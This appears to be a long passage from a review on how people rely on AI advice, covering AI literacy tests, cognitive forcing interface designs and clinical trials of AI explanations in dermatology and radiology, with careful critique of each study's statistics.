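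The general test had questions such as which research field is part of AI. A second test described workplace situations. In one question, an AI predicts aircraft landing gear failures, but the engineers' reports used to check it contain vague entries such as "mechanical issue". Trainees had to recognise that inconsistent labels make it hard for the model to learn useful patterns. Scores on this test did correlate with performance on several of the practical tasks. However, the groups were small, with 13 trainees in each round and five people for comparison, and the researchers proposed the second test as a measure of AI literacy only after seeing how well it worked.

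Measurement is also a problem in medicine, where Tzortzatou Nanopoulou found no validated test of whether clinicians or patients can evaluate AI outputs. The best-known questionnaire on finding health information online dates from 2006 and relies on people's ratings of their own competence, which they tend to overestimate. She suggests, as a hypothesis to test, that a lack of AI literacy contributed to some well-known failures of medical AI, including a widely used sepsis alarm that performed poorly at its standard settings. The sepsis failure could equally mean that the hospitals needed a better model.

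### Physicians with 20 hours of training

Two trials in Pakistan involved much longer training. All the physicians had completed a 20-hour course on what language models can do, how to write prompts and how to evaluate the answers critically. In the first trial, *The impact of large language models on diagnostic reasoning among LLM-trained physicians*, 58 of them worked through descriptions of up to six patients. Those who could use the AI scored 71.4% for diagnostic reasoning, compared with 42.6% for those who had only conventional resources.

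The researchers say the result is evidence of a critical need for AI education. But both groups had taken the course, so the trial measured the benefit of having the AI, not of the training. The AI alone also scored 11.5 percentage points higher than the physicians who used it, so they must sometimes have ignored or missed good advice. LUMS, the researchers' university, reports that the AI was GPT-4o and that physicians did better than it in 31% of cases. These cases involved warning signs or details of the patient's circumstances that the AI seems to have missed.

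*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (Qazi, Ali and colleagues, 2025) then tested what happens when the advice is wrong. The researchers randomly divided 44 physicians into two groups and gave them 75 minutes to diagnose six fictitious patients. Both groups could consult ChatGPT-4o's recommendations, but the researchers had inserted errors into one group's recommendations for three of the patients. About 70% of participants chose to use the recommendations, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*.

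The physicians with error-free advice scored 84.9%, and those with some wrong advice scored 73.3%. After statistical adjustment, the difference was 14.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). These averages include the three patients for whom both groups had correct advice. If the groups did equally well on those patients, the wrong advice lowered scores by an average of about 28 points on the others. The physicians' preferred diagnosis was right in 90.5% of cases with error-free advice and 76.1% with some wrong advice.

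The trial shows that a 20-hour course didn't make physicians immune to wrong advice. It can't show whether the course helped, because it had no untrained group for comparison. Untrained physicians might have lost the same 14 points, or they might have lost 25. Medical experience doesn't fully protect physicians either, since wrong suggestions also misled very experienced radiologists in an experiment described in *Augmentation or erosion*. Qazi's group has since tried adding a prompt to the interface (*Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*).

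The course covered language models in general. It couldn't have taught the physicians which of the six recommendations would be wrong, because the researchers had inserted the errors themselves and hadn't based them on GPT-4o's usual weaknesses. To catch the errors, a physician had to compare the advice with the patient's symptoms and know enough medicine to see the conflict. A course that taught real failure patterns might work better against real errors, but this trial didn't test that.

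### Two nurses and a sepsis model

A hospital can train a few staff to interpret an AI's outputs for the colleagues who use them. Duke Health, a hospital system in North Carolina, developed the sepsis model that Nyrup and Robinson discuss. *The Human Body is a Black Box* (2019) describes the project, Sepsis Watch, which began in the adult emergency department. Nyrup and Robinson report that Duke trained a team of two nurses to monitor the model continuously and translate its outputs into actions for the specialists treating each patient.

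The nurses knew how the model worked, but they also learned from using it. Someone who follows every alarm sees far more of them than a doctor who treats a few of the patients, and so has more chances to notice which are false. If part of the skill comes only with practice, as Nyrup and Robinson argue, no card or course can replace this experience. Working with the model can also reveal questions that its developers didn't know they had to answer.

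The arrangement makes doctors depend on the nurses' judgement as well as the model's output, and a hospital has to pay people to do this work. Duke's project team thought that interpreting the outputs deserved more recognition, and that involving clinical staff in the design had helped build trust. Its account is a case study by people who worked on the system, with a qualitative evaluation by the research institute Data & Society. It shows that the arrangement can work in a busy hospital, but not how much of any benefit to patients came from the nurses.

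### Learning chess from AlphaZero

When nobody has the knowledge users need, as in the car-park example, the model might be a source of it. In *Bridging the Human-AI Knowledge Gap*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023) tried to teach chess grandmasters ideas from AlphaZero, a Google DeepMind program that learned chess by playing against itself and became stronger than any person.

The researchers looked for concepts in the internal values that AlphaZero's network calculates for each position. They compared positions along the line of play AlphaZero preferred with positions along worse lines, and searched for a pattern in those values that separated the two. They kept only concepts that seemed new compared with human games and that another network could learn from example positions, because a person probably couldn't learn a concept from the examples if a network couldn't.

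Four grandmasters first solved puzzles based on the concepts. They then studied the moves AlphaZero would have played in those positions, and finally tried new puzzles based on the same concepts. All four did better on the new puzzles. The researchers never defined the concepts for them in words, so the grandmasters had to work them out from the moves.

The study had only four players and no control group, so it can't separate the effect of learning the concepts from the effect of practice. It also had two advantages that are rare in medicine. The students were among the best players in the world, and AlphaZero was so strong that they had good reason to believe its moves were better than their own. If a medical model linked an unfamiliar pattern in a scan to recovery, doctors would have to find out whether the pattern was a real discovery or misleading, like the asthma rule, before they taught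 it.

### When the model changes

Lessons about a particular model may become outdated when a company replaces it. On the same 4,900 maths problems, Stringham and colleagues found five groups with an error ratio above 0.5 for GPT-3.5-turbo, covering 37.6% of its errors, but only one for the later GPT-4o, covering 11.2%. A user who learned to avoid GPT-3.5-turbo for all five kinds of problem, and then treated GPT-4o the same way, would have avoided it for at least four kinds on which it failed less often. Both models are now several generations old.

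Outdated lessons can be worse than none. In the earlier example, users who ignored the model in a group of 90 cases got 63 right, while the model got 45. Suppose a new model gets 85 of the 90 right. Users who still follow the old advice will get 22 fewer right than if they relied on the new model, because the training that used to prevent overreliance now causes underreliance.

Developers can run the first two stages again for each new model, which is a good reason to automate them. But they need cases with known answers, and they need more of them as models improve. They need about 1,000 cases to collect 200 errors from a model that is wrong 20% of the time, and about 10,000 if it is wrong 2% of the time. Users also have to forget the old patterns and learn the new ones. The experiments on failure patterns tested people in the same session as the lessons, so they don't show how much people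 would remember after a month, or whether they could update what they had learned.

General knowledge about AI lasts longer, but it can also go out of date. Bogart and colleagues started from an existing AI literacy test and dropped 17 of its questions because they were obscure, outdated or off topic. One of the dropped questions suggested that people could recognise an AI by making ironic remarks, but language models can now understand irony. Knowing how to read a SHAP chart stays useful as long as the software produces SHAP charts, and a doctor's knowledge that asthma is dangerous will be useful with any model.

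## Making users reason before they accept an answer

A doctor who knows that asthma is dangerous will catch the pneumonia model's mistake only if she thinks about asthma before she accepts the output. Whether she does depends partly on when and how the software shows her the answer. People tend to anchor on the first answer they see and adjust it too little. *Towards the New XAI* (Le, Miller and colleagues, 2024) cites studies in which people who saw the AI's answer before giving their own were faster and more confident, but also overrelied on it more. Experiments in dermatology have also found that the order matters.

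People also save effort. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) argue in *To Trust or to Think* that users form a general rule about when to follow the AI, rarely think through each output and its explanation, and may take the presence of an explanation as a sign that the AI is competent. Relying on a general rule can be sensible. Suppose an AI is right 95% of the time, and a doctor who spends a minute checking each output catches half of its errors. In 100 outputs she corrects 2.5 errors on average, so each correction takes 40 minutes of checking. If the AI improves to 99%, each correction takes 200 minutes.

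Some explanations make an answer easier to check, as the drawn route did in the maze experiment. Cognitive forcing instead makes users do some of the thinking even if they would not have chosen to. The idea comes from medicine, where doctors use checklists, pause deliberately before making a diagnosis, and follow rules that require them to exclude an alternative first.

### Answering first, waiting or asking for help

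Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos tested three forcing designs. In one, participants gave their own answer, then saw the AI's suggestion and explanation and could change their mind. In another, they had to wait 30 seconds for the suggestion. In the third, it appeared only if they clicked a button. For comparison, some participants saw the suggestion and explanation immediately, and some had no AI.

The 199 online participants looked at pictures of meals. For each meal, they had to choose the ingredient highest in carbohydrates and a low-carbohydrate replacement that tasted similar, each from a list of about ten. The simulated AI was right for 75% of the meals. When it was wrong, it had overlooked the main source of carbohydrates and suggested replacing something else. Its explanation listed the ingredients it had recognised, so people could notice the omission by comparing the list with the picture.

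These are the results for the first choice, which ingredient to remove:

| | No AI | Immediate explanations | Forcing designs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right, all meals | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Right, when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Followed the AI when it was wrong | – | 64% | 48% |

Forcing reduced overreliance, but people still did far worse on meals the AI got wrong than people who had no AI. The three forcing designs didn't differ significantly from each other. Overall accuracy hardly changed, which suggests that forcing also made people miss some good advice. Judging from the averages, accuracy on meals the AI got right fell from roughly 72% to 67%. Le and colleagues cite a similar problem among radiologists, who used an AI's advice less if they had to judge the image first, even when the AI was more accurate.

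Buçinca and colleagues report that people liked the most effective designs least. Their evidence is that participants who did better on the AI's mistakes tended to trust and like the system less. Average trust was 3.72 out of 5 with forcing and 3.91 without, and average preference was 3.62 and 3.78. Neither difference was statistically significant, though people did find the forcing designs more complex. The correlation may also arise partly because people who notice an AI's mistakes have good reason to trust it less.

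The researchers also split participants by need for cognition, a measure of how much someone enjoys effortful thinking. On the meals the AI got wrong, forcing raised the share of fully correct replacements from 2% to 11% in the higher-scoring half and from 3% to 6% in the lower-scoring half, where the rise could be chance. But on the first choice alone, both halves improved by a similar amount (from 8% to 29% and from 9% to 26%, respectively), so the benefit was less one-sided than the results for fully correct replacements suggest. Only the higher-scoring half clearly trusted and liked the forcing designs less.

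### Leaving the last step to the user

A partial explanation gives users information that helps them work out an answer without stating it. Gajos and Mamykina (2022), in *Do People Engage Cognitively with AI?*, asked people which of two meals contained more of a given nutrient. A simulated AI that was always right might provide the explanation "Avocados are a significant source of fat" without recommending a meal, so participants had to work out for themselves which meal contained avocado.

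Every participant answered three questions about each nutritional fact, one before the AI's help, one with it and one afterwards without it. The figures below show how much people improved on their first answers, roughly as a share of the improvement possible. The last column covers facts for which they got no help and learned only whether their answers were right. Each row is a separate experiment with 221 to 268 people.

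| Help from the AI | With the help | Afterwards | Afterwards, if they had no help |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recommendation and explanation | 34% | 21% | 19% |
| Own answer first, then both | 39% | 12% | 16% |
| Explanation only | 42% | 34% | 14% |

All three designs improved the immediate decision, but people learned from the AI only when it gave an explanation without a recommendation. Gajos and Mamykina repeated that experiment with new participants and got the same result. Surprisingly, answering first didn't help people learn. They suggest that answering first may make people think harder about what they already know without making them combine it with what the AI tells them.

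People took the learning test within minutes of getting help, so it doesn't show what they would remember later. Because the AI was never wrong, the experiments also can't show whether partial explanations reduce overreliance. *Contrastive Explanations That Anticipate Human Misconceptions Can Improve Human Decision-Making Skills* (2024) tests another way to teach, which keeps the AI's recommendation but explains only how it differs from the choice a person would probably have made.

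### Evidence for and against each option

Miller (2023), in *Explainable AI is Dead, Long Live Explainable AI!*, thinks that most forcing designs don't go far enough. Miller imagines two friends who give advice. Bluster announces an answer and defends it, while Prudence asks what you are considering and gives you the evidence for and against it. An AI that makes users wait before showing its answer still acts like Bluster. Miller proposes "evaluative AI", which would work like Prudence.

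In Miller's example, a doctor examines a skin lesion that could be any of seven conditions. The software highlights the three most likely without choosing one. If the doctor selects basal cell carcinoma, a skin cancer, the software shows that the lesion's colour, scarring and occasional bleeding support this diagnosis, but that its asymmetry and itchiness count against it. The doctor can then examine the other options in the same way. Miller cites a study of trainee anaesthetists which found that those who got stuck on one idea did badly, and those who kept an open mind about everything did little better. The best trainees quickly settled on a diagnosis and then looked for evidence against it.

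Miller limits the proposal to important decisions that people make rarely enough to have time for them. Using it would probably take more mental effort than following a recommendation, and people who ignore explanations might also ignore evidence.

Le and colleagues tested the idea on 302 people who judged whether houses had sold for a low, medium or high price. The evidence came from six facts about each house, such as its age and location. For each fact and each price level, the software calculated

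weight of evidence = log (how common the fact is at that price level ÷ how common it is at the others)

This value is the logarithm of the weight a doctor would use to combine the coma model's score with a blood test. If old houses are three times as common among cheap houses as among the rest, then being old is evidence that a house is cheap. A negative value indicates evidence against a low price.

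One group saw the AI's answer and the evidence about it. A second saw the same evidence without the answer, and a third saw the evidence about all three price levels, also without an answer.

| | Answer and its evidence | Evidence about the AI's answer only | Evidence about all prices |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreed with the AI when it was wrong | 74% | 54% | 53% |
| Disagreed with the AI when it was right | 18% | 41% | 24% |

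The second group often ignored the evidence, apparently because they couldn't tell which price it was about. A partial explanation works only if people can work out an answer from it, which is easier with an avocado than with these prices. The third group estimated probabilities slightly better than the others and took no longer, about 18 minutes for the whole task.

However, the AI was wrong about half of the houses, which favours any design that makes people follow it less. Showing people evidence about all prices instead of a recommendation reduced their agreement with the AI by 21 percentage points when it was wrong and by 7 when it was right. Even if these effects stayed the same with a better AI, and everyone who stopped following a wrong answer found the right one, people would make more correct decisions with the evidence than with the recommendation only when the AI was right less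 than about 76% of the time.

Evidence can also mislead. For one house, all the evidence pointed to a medium price, and several facts counted strongly against a high one. In a follow-up group, everyone who saw this evidence chose medium, but the actual price was high.

*An Empirical Examination of the Evaluative AI Framework* (Kornowicz, 2024) reports a less encouraging result. In the experiment, 375 people in Germany estimated the probability that someone earned more than the median income. They were scored on the average squared difference between the estimate and the truth, so lower is better and always answering 50% would give 0.25. People who could open evidence for and against scored 0.23, compared with 0.20 for people without AI and 0.17 for those who saw only the AI's estimate. These differences could be chance, partly because each person judged only four cases. People who could open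 the evidence took about 52 seconds per case, compared with 41 for those who saw only the estimate. Le's participants saw the evidence automatically, while Kornowicz's had to click for it, and only 63% opened both sides every time.

Experiments often disagree in this way. Of the 22 experiments that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, seven found that an intervention improved people's reliance on AI, five found that it made reliance worse, and six found no explicit effect.

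### Comparing an X-ray with confirmed cases

In *2-Factor Retrieval for Improved Human-AI Decision Making in Radiology*, Solomon, Jalilian and colleagues (2024) tried to make it easier for doctors to check an AI's diagnosis. If the AI labels a chest X-ray "pneumothorax", or collapsed lung, the software also shows four X-rays in which physicians have confirmed a pneumothorax. The doctor compares them with the patient's image. The method has two "factors" because the AI has to retrieve suitable images and the doctor has to see the resemblance.

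The 69 participants, 25 of them radiologists, each diagnosed 12 X-rays by choosing from a list of 14 options. Each doctor saw three X-rays with the retrieved images, three with the AI's label and an optional heat map, three with the label alone and three without AI. The researchers chose the X-rays so that the AI was right about two thirds of them.

| Doctors' accuracy | AI right | AI wrong |
|---|---|---|
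| Label and retrieved X-rays | 69% | 27% |
| Label and heat map | 65% | 25% |
| Label alone | 64% | 27% |
| No AI | 45% | 24% |

The label made a large difference when it was right, but the retrieved images added only five more points. That is well within the margin of error, since the 95% confidence intervals are 57% to 81% with the images and 51% to 76% with the label alone. When the AI was wrong, the images made no difference. Doctors without AI also did badly on those X-rays, so the cases were probably hard to diagnose even for a doctor who distrusted the label.

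Solomon and colleagues suggest that the images help most when doctors are unsure. In low-confidence decisions, accuracy was about 30% with the images and 15% with the label alone, but these subgroups are small. The images show only what the AI's diagnosis looks like. A doctor deciding between pneumothorax and another condition might learn more from seeing examples of both, as in Miller's proposal.

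### Questioning a language model's plan

Language models often write a plan before a long piece of work, which gives users a chance to catch a mistake early. In *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans*, Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026) had 214 people review GPT-4o's plans and drafts for five writing tasks, such as summarising a news article. Three of the plans contained a deliberate error, for example a missing step, which carried over into the draft. One group had to say what the AI had assumed in one of its steps, a second had to say what would happen if the most important step failed or changed, a third did both, and a fourth did neither.

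People who looked for assumptions overrelied the least, and people who answered "what if" questions overrelied the most. The difference between these two groups is unlikely to be due to chance, but neither clearly differed from the group without questions. Asking both kinds of question didn't help either. The paper's conclusion that looking for assumptions "most effectively reduced overreliance" is stronger than this comparison supports.

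A second analysis adjusted for differences between people and tasks. It linked the assumption questions to less accurate feedback than no questions, but it also linked the flawed plans to more accurate feedback than the sound ones, the opposite of the raw results. Right and wrong may have been swapped in that analysis. If so, its results would support the assumption questions. The questions didn't noticeably increase mental effort. Participants found the "what if" questions more helpful, although they worked less well.

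Other results with language models are mixed too. *Is That Clear?* (2026) cites an experiment in which questions that prompted people to reason about a model's answer helped them spot flawed claims. *From Text to Trust* (2025) added written analyses by a language model to another AI's predictions of income and reoffending. This didn't significantly change accuracy, overreliance or underreliance, whether people saw the analyses step by step or all at once. The chance to ask more questions isn't enough by itself to stop people from accepting wrong answers. In a small study in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025), ChatGPT's first answer was wrong 13 times, and people ended up agreeing with it in nine of those cases.

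### Deadlines and habits

A 30-second delay on each scan would add 50 minutes to the day of a radiologist who reads 100 scans. None of the experiments in this section compared people with and without a deadline or followed them beyond one session, so they don't show whether the gains would last under time pressure or over months of use. A doctor in a hurry could enter a careless first answer just to see the AI's. After the first case, Kornowicz's participants opened the evidence sooner, though they may have just become familiar with the task. Repeated use could also help if partial explanations keep teaching people things they remember.

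Buçinca and colleagues suggest saving the strictest designs for the few cases where they are likely to improve the decision. This would avoid most of the extra time these designs take, but the software would have to identify which of its answers were doubtful, and users would have no protection against errors the AI made with high confidence. *Adjust for Trust* (2025) instead describes an assistant that adapts to the user's trust, giving reasons for its answer when trust is low and reasons against it when trust is high.

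## Trials of explanations in medical diagnosis

Most experiments on how people use AI advice involve meals, house prices or other things that anyone can judge. Diagnosis is a harder test, because users range from patients who know almost nothing about a disease to specialists with decades of practice. Researchers usually study it with vignettes, which are short descriptions or images of cases whose diagnosis is already known. This lets them choose cases where the AI is wrong and see how people respond.

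*Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, a systematic review, found 34 studies that measured how explanations affected clinicians' decisions. The count looks encouraging, with 23 studies reporting a positive effect, six a mixed one, four none and one a negative one. But only six studies measured safety, of which two found an improvement and two found harm. Counting studies also gives a small study as much weight as a large one, and an average improvement can hide what happens when the AI makes a mistake.

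### A deliberately biased model

Heat maps exposed biased models in some of the experiments on wolves and nurses, but they did not protect clinicians from a biased model in *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (Jabbour and colleagues, 2023). In that study, 457 clinicians judged cases of acute respiratory failure, in which the lungs suddenly stop exchanging enough oxygen or carbon dioxide. They had help from a sound model or from one that the researchers had deliberately biased.

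The results may differ from those of the wolf experiment because the tasks were different. The students in that experiment only had to decide whether to trust the model. A clinician making a diagnosis is thinking about the patient, and a single odd heat map could reflect a fault in the model, a fault in the heat map or a sign of disease that the clinician has missed.

### Lay people and moles

*Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology* (Xu, Hu and colleagues, 2025) reports two experiments with photos of skin. In the first, 623 people without medical training read a short lesson on warning signs such as an irregular border. Each person then decided whether each of 12 photos showed a melanoma (a dangerous skin cancer) or a nevus (an ordinary mole). An AI classifier also judged the photos, which the researchers chose so that it classified ten of the 12 correctly.

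Each participant saw the classifier's answer in one of four formats. Some saw only the answer and the classifier's confidence. The rest also got a Grad-CAM heat map, three similar photos with the same diagnosis, or a written explanation by GPT-4V, an OpenAI model that can process images. The table shows how many percentage points each format added to participants' accuracy.

| Format | All photos | AI right | AI wrong |
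|---|---|---|---|
| Answer and confidence only | +4.8 | +8.6 | −14.6 |
| With a heat map | +5.5 | +9.5 | −15.3 |
| With similar photos | +6.3 | +10.9 | −17.0 |
| With a written explanation | +7.7 | +13.4 | −21.1 |

Written explanations produced the largest gain on photos the AI got right and the largest loss on photos it got wrong. Within either group of photos, the differences between text and the other formats could be chance. But the gap between the two groups was 34.5 points with text and 23.2 with the answer alone, a difference that is unlikely to be chance. Text seems to have made people follow the AI more, whether it was right or wrong.

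A classifier made the diagnosis, and the researchers asked GPT-4V to explain it to a lay person, whether it was right or wrong. GPT-4V could not see how the classifier had reached its answer, so it could only find features in the photo that fitted that answer. The researchers also told it to list only criteria it was certain of, which they acknowledge may have made the text sound more confident. In one case, the classifier mistook an unusual but harmless mole for a melanoma, and GPT-4V pointed out that one half of the mole didn't match the other. This is a real warning sign for melanoma, so it sounds like a good reason to anyone who doesn't know that harmless moles can look like this too.

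Three dermatologists rated how correct and informative the explanations were. When the AI was right but the explanation was poor, text still improved people's accuracy by 9 to 12 points more than similar photos or heat maps did. Lay people found vague or generic explanations more convincing, according to Zewe's MIT News article on the study, *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise*. When the AI was wrong, people's confidence matched their accuracy less closely with text than with the other formats.

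Overall, accuracy rose from 69.7% without the AI to 75.8% with it, but people would have reached 83.3% by accepting every one of its answers. Almost all of the improvement came from harmless moles, where accuracy rose by 11 points. On melanomas, accuracy rose by half a point, which could easily be chance. The AI might therefore save some people an unnecessary appointment, but the experiment gives no evidence that it would help them catch a cancer.

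These figures come from a preprint; the published version appeared in *Nature Medicine* in August 2026. *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, an article from the lead author's department, Columbia DBMI, rounds the gain and loss for text to 13% and 21%. In it, Xu suggests that health software for the public should help people prepare for an appointment, for example by listing what they noticed, what is still uncertain and what to ask the doctor.

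### Doctors and skin diseases

In the second experiment, 153 primary care doctors had the much harder task of naming the disease in each of 12 photos. They could enter up to three diagnoses in order. Most photos showed one of four conditions, including eczema and the rash of Lyme disease, and the AI was right about roughly 79% of them.

Without the AI, the doctors' first diagnosis was right 11.5% of the time. Accuracy rose by 25.8 percentage points when they saw only the AI's answer and confidence, 21.6 with a heat map, 21.0 with similar photos and 17.7 with a written explanation. The order is almost the reverse of that for lay people, and Zewe reports that doctors did best with the prediction alone. But in the preprint, the differences between formats could easily be due to chance.

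When the AI was wrong, the doctors' accuracy changed by at most about two percentage points. Xu and colleagues conclude that the doctors relied on their own expertise and resisted the bad advice. That may be true, but the doctors were right only 11.5% of the time, so their accuracy had very little room to fall. A doctor who replaced one wrong diagnosis with the AI's different wrong diagnosis would have followed bad advice without lowering the score. The AI-trained physicians in Pakistan had much more accuracy to lose, and wrong advice clearly lowered their scores.

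The doctors also ignored a lot of good advice. By a rough calculation, they put the right disease first on only about 40% of the photos that the AI got right. Their results look better if all three of their diagnoses count, with accuracy rising from 16.1% to almost 60%. Many of them apparently kept their own first choice and added the AI's suggestion below it. This could be a sensible way to use an uncertain tool in a clinic, because a doctor can test for more than one disease.

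The researchers gave the same photos to 320 medical students to separate the effect of expertise from the difficulty of the task. They labelled as "deferential" any participant who was right only on photos the AI also got right. The share of deferential participants was 6.7 percentage points lower among doctors than among students, and 7.3 points lower among people who knew more about skin disease.

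This supports the idea that expertise protects people, but the measure of deference is flawed because it partly reflects skill. Participants saw only two or three photos that the AI got wrong. A doctor who ignored the AI and was right 11.5% of the time would miss both of two such photos 78% of the time (0.885²), if those photos were as hard as the others, and would then usually count as deferential. We would therefore also expect deferential lay people to have been less accurate before they saw the AI's answer, and they were (65.8%, compared with 72.5% for the rest).

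There is also some doubt about who took part. The researchers recruited the doctors through online networks and clinical platforms, and their statistical analysis includes an estimate for doctors under 18, so a few people must have misreported their age or profession.

Written explanations may have helped doctors judge their own answers. The correlation between their confidence and accuracy was 0.49 with text and 0.08 without the AI. Higher confidence on its own is less useful. *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances trust and confidence in diagnosing melanoma* (2024) found that dermatologists were more confident in their diagnoses, and trusted the AI more, when it gave explanations. Xu and colleagues cite that study as agreeing with their finding that no format clearly led to better final diagnoses than the others.

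### Seeing the AI's answer first

In both skin experiments, half the participants made a diagnosis before seeing the AI's answer and could then change it. The rest saw the answer immediately and later reconsidered their diagnosis with the answer hidden. Everyone had two attempts and the same information, so any difference in the final diagnoses should come from the order.

Final accuracy did not clearly differ. Lay people who answered first did half a point better and doctors who answered first did two points worse, differences that chance could easily produce. The preprint's abstract nevertheless reports that showing the AI's answer first led to worse results in both groups when the AI was wrong. The evidence for this is that the share of deferential participants was higher, by 8.4 percentage points among lay people on average and by 19 points among doctors with written explanations. Adjusting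 for differences between the doctors reduced the 19 points to 12, and neither increase was statistically significant.

Columbia DBMI calls the effect on doctors noticeable and concludes that their ability to catch errors depends on thinking for themselves first. This conclusion fits the research on anchoring, but this experiment supports it only weakly.

Delaying AI suggestions can also make them less useful. In an earlier trial, general practitioners received diagnostic suggestions for simulated patients either before or after forming a first idea of what was wrong. *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* (Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues, 2026) reports that early suggestions clearly improved accuracy and late ones hardly did. A doctor who has settled on a diagnosis may stop looking, so a late suggestion is easy to dismiss even when it's right.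 The best order probably depends on whether doctors in a given clinic more often follow bad suggestions or miss diagnoses they never thought of. Zewe mentions a compromise in which the doctor proposes a diagnosis first and the AI then suggests other conditions to consider.

### Radiologists and a chain of thought

Spitzer and colleagues tested written explanations on 101 American radiologists, who had almost 14 years of experience on average. The radiologists typed in a diagnosis for each of 20 published cases, which included a short description and one or two CT or MRI images. One group had no AI. The other three each saw GPT-4 output in a different format: a single diagnosis with little or no explanation, a ranked list of five possible diagnoses with a short reason for each, or a chain of thought that led to a single diagnosis.

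| Format | GPT-4 alone | Radiologists' gain over no AI (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Single diagnosis | 75% | +5.0 points (−1.8 to 11.8) |
| Ranked list | 65% for the first diagnosis, 80% for any of the five | +2.5 points (−4.0 to 9.0) |
| Chain of thought | 80% | +12.2 points (5.3 to 19.2) |

The chain of thought also beat the single diagnosis by 7.2 points and the list by 9.7. Both differences were statistically significant, the first only barely. Spitzer and colleagues conclude that step-by-step reasoning helps radiologists find and correct the AI's errors.

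But the groups saw different diagnoses as well as different explanations, because the researchers used a separate prompt for each format. GPT-4 was right in 16 of the 20 cases when asked for a chain of thought and in 15 when asked for a single diagnosis. That extra correct case could account for up to five points of the chain-of-thought group's 7.2-point advantage in accuracy over the single-diagnosis group. When asked for a list, GPT-4 put the correct diagnosis first in only 13 cases and second in another three.

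Spitzer and colleagues first adjusted statistically for whether GPT-4's diagnosis and explanation were correct, and radiologists were still most accurate with the chain of thought. They then looked only at cases where the diagnoses and explanations were right in all three formats or wrong in all three. On these cases, radiologists were right 77.6% of the time without AI, 89.6% with a single diagnosis, 95.8% with the list and 94.0% with the chain of thought, which no longer had a significant effect.

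The matched cases can't settle the question either. Judging from the percentages, only eight of the 20 cases were left, and they were easy enough that the radiologists had little room to improve. The groups were also small (the chain-of-thought group had 23 people), and nobody measured how well the radiologists performed without AI. When the researchers adjusted for the radiologists' experience and other characteristics, chain-of-thought's advantage over the other two AI formats was no longer statistically significant.

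When GPT-4 was wrong, the radiologists agreed with it in 30% of cases with a chain of thought and 25% to 31% with a single diagnosis, depending on whether the brief explanation was correct. So the chain of thought didn't noticeably help them reject errors, compared with a brief explanation. When GPT-4 was right, they agreed with it in 91% to 94% of cases with a chain of thought and 81% to 90% with a single diagnosis. The advantage over the single diagnosis therefore seems to come mostly from correct diagnoses, which the chain-of-thought group saw more often and accepted more readily.

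The radiologists who saw the list did much worse on the cases GPT-4 got wrong, and agreed with its first diagnosis in 63% to 80% of those cases. Spitzer and colleagues suggest that a list of five looks complete, so people stop considering other diagnoses. Like Miller's proposal, the list shows several options, but it ranks them from most to least likely, so it still recommends one. It also gives only a short reason for each option, whereas Miller would show the evidence for and against.

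### Text, heat maps or both

Radiologists know enough to check a written argument about a scan. *Fool Me Once?* (Kayser, Menzat and colleagues, 2024) studied 85 less experienced doctors and medical students, who had learned to read chest X-rays but weren't radiologists. Each participant judged 80 X-rays. For each X-ray, an AI suggested one finding, such as pneumonia, and the participant said whether it was definitely present, maybe present or not present. The AI was right in 70% of cases. Twenty of the X-rays came with no explanation, 20 with a heat map, 20 with a written explanation and 20 with both.

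Averaged over all cases, the formats made no clear difference. But when the AI was wrong, participants were 6.2 points less accurate with text than with heat maps, and 7.3 points less accurate than with text and heat maps together. Participants agreed with the AI in 67.3% of cases with text, compared with an average of 63.8% in the other conditions.

The study is unusual because it also measured the quality of each explanation. Three expert radiologists rated how much of it was factually correct. This is different from whether the AI's suggestion was right, because an explanation can describe real features of an X-ray but support the wrong diagnosis, or support the right diagnosis with features that aren't there.

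Good explanations helped when the AI was right and did harm when it was wrong. If an AI wrongly reports a partly collapsed lung and its heat map highlights an irrelevant area, a doctor may suspect a mistake. If the AI instead gives a text explanation that accurately describes what is visible in the image, the doctor has less reason to doubt the diagnosis. In cases like the second, participants were about 10 percentage points more likely to agree with the AI than if they had no explanation.

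Text and heat maps together worked best when right suggestions came with good explanations and wrong suggestions came with poor ones. Participants were then 7.1 points more accurate than with text alone and 4.5 points more accurate than with heat maps alone. Kayser and colleagues think that people compared the text with the highlighted region to judge whether the AI was right. If so, a heat map would be useful for checking the text even if it explains little by itself. The finding comes from many comparisons between small groups of cases, so it needs to be replicated.

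The participants' preferences would have been a bad guide. On average, they ranked text explanations first and heat maps last, below no explanation. They also thought the AI with heat maps was 17% less accurate than the AI with text, although the same classifier produced both sets of suggestions.

### Why the results differ

The trials used different people, tasks and measures, so the figures in this table aren't directly comparable.

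| Study | Participants and task | AI accuracy | Effect overall | When the AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jabbour and colleagues | 457 clinicians, acute respiratory failure | One sound and one biased model | – | Explanations didn't protect clinicians from the biased model |
| Xu and colleagues, first experiment | 623 lay people, moles | 83% | +7.7 points with text, +4.8 with the answer alone | −21.1 points with text, −14.6 with the answer alone |
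| Xu and colleagues, second experiment | 153 primary care doctors, skin diseases | 79% | +17.7 points with text, +25.8 with the answer alone (may be chance) | Hardly any change, but little accuracy to lose |
| Spitzer and colleagues | 101 radiologists, CT and MRI cases | 65% to 80%, depending on format | +12.2 points with a chain of thought, +5.0 with a single diagnosis | Agreed with 30% of errors with a chain of thought, 25% to 31% with a single diagnosis |
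| Kayser and colleagues | 85 doctors and students, chest X-rays | 70% | No clear difference between formats | 7.3 points less accurate with text than with text and a heat map |

Part of the disagreement is arithmetic. If p is the share of cases the AI gets right, then

change in accuracy = p × gain when the AI is right − (1 − p) × loss when it is wrong

For lay people given written explanations, the net gain is 0.833 × 13.4 − 0.167 × 21.1, or about 7.6 points. If people reacted the same way to an AI that was right 61% of the time, the gain would disappear, and with a less accurate AI they would do better alone. Written explanations would do worse than the AI's answer alone if the AI was right less than about 58% of the time. Whether an explanation that only makes people agree more looks good or bad in a trial will therefore depend on how accurate the AI is.

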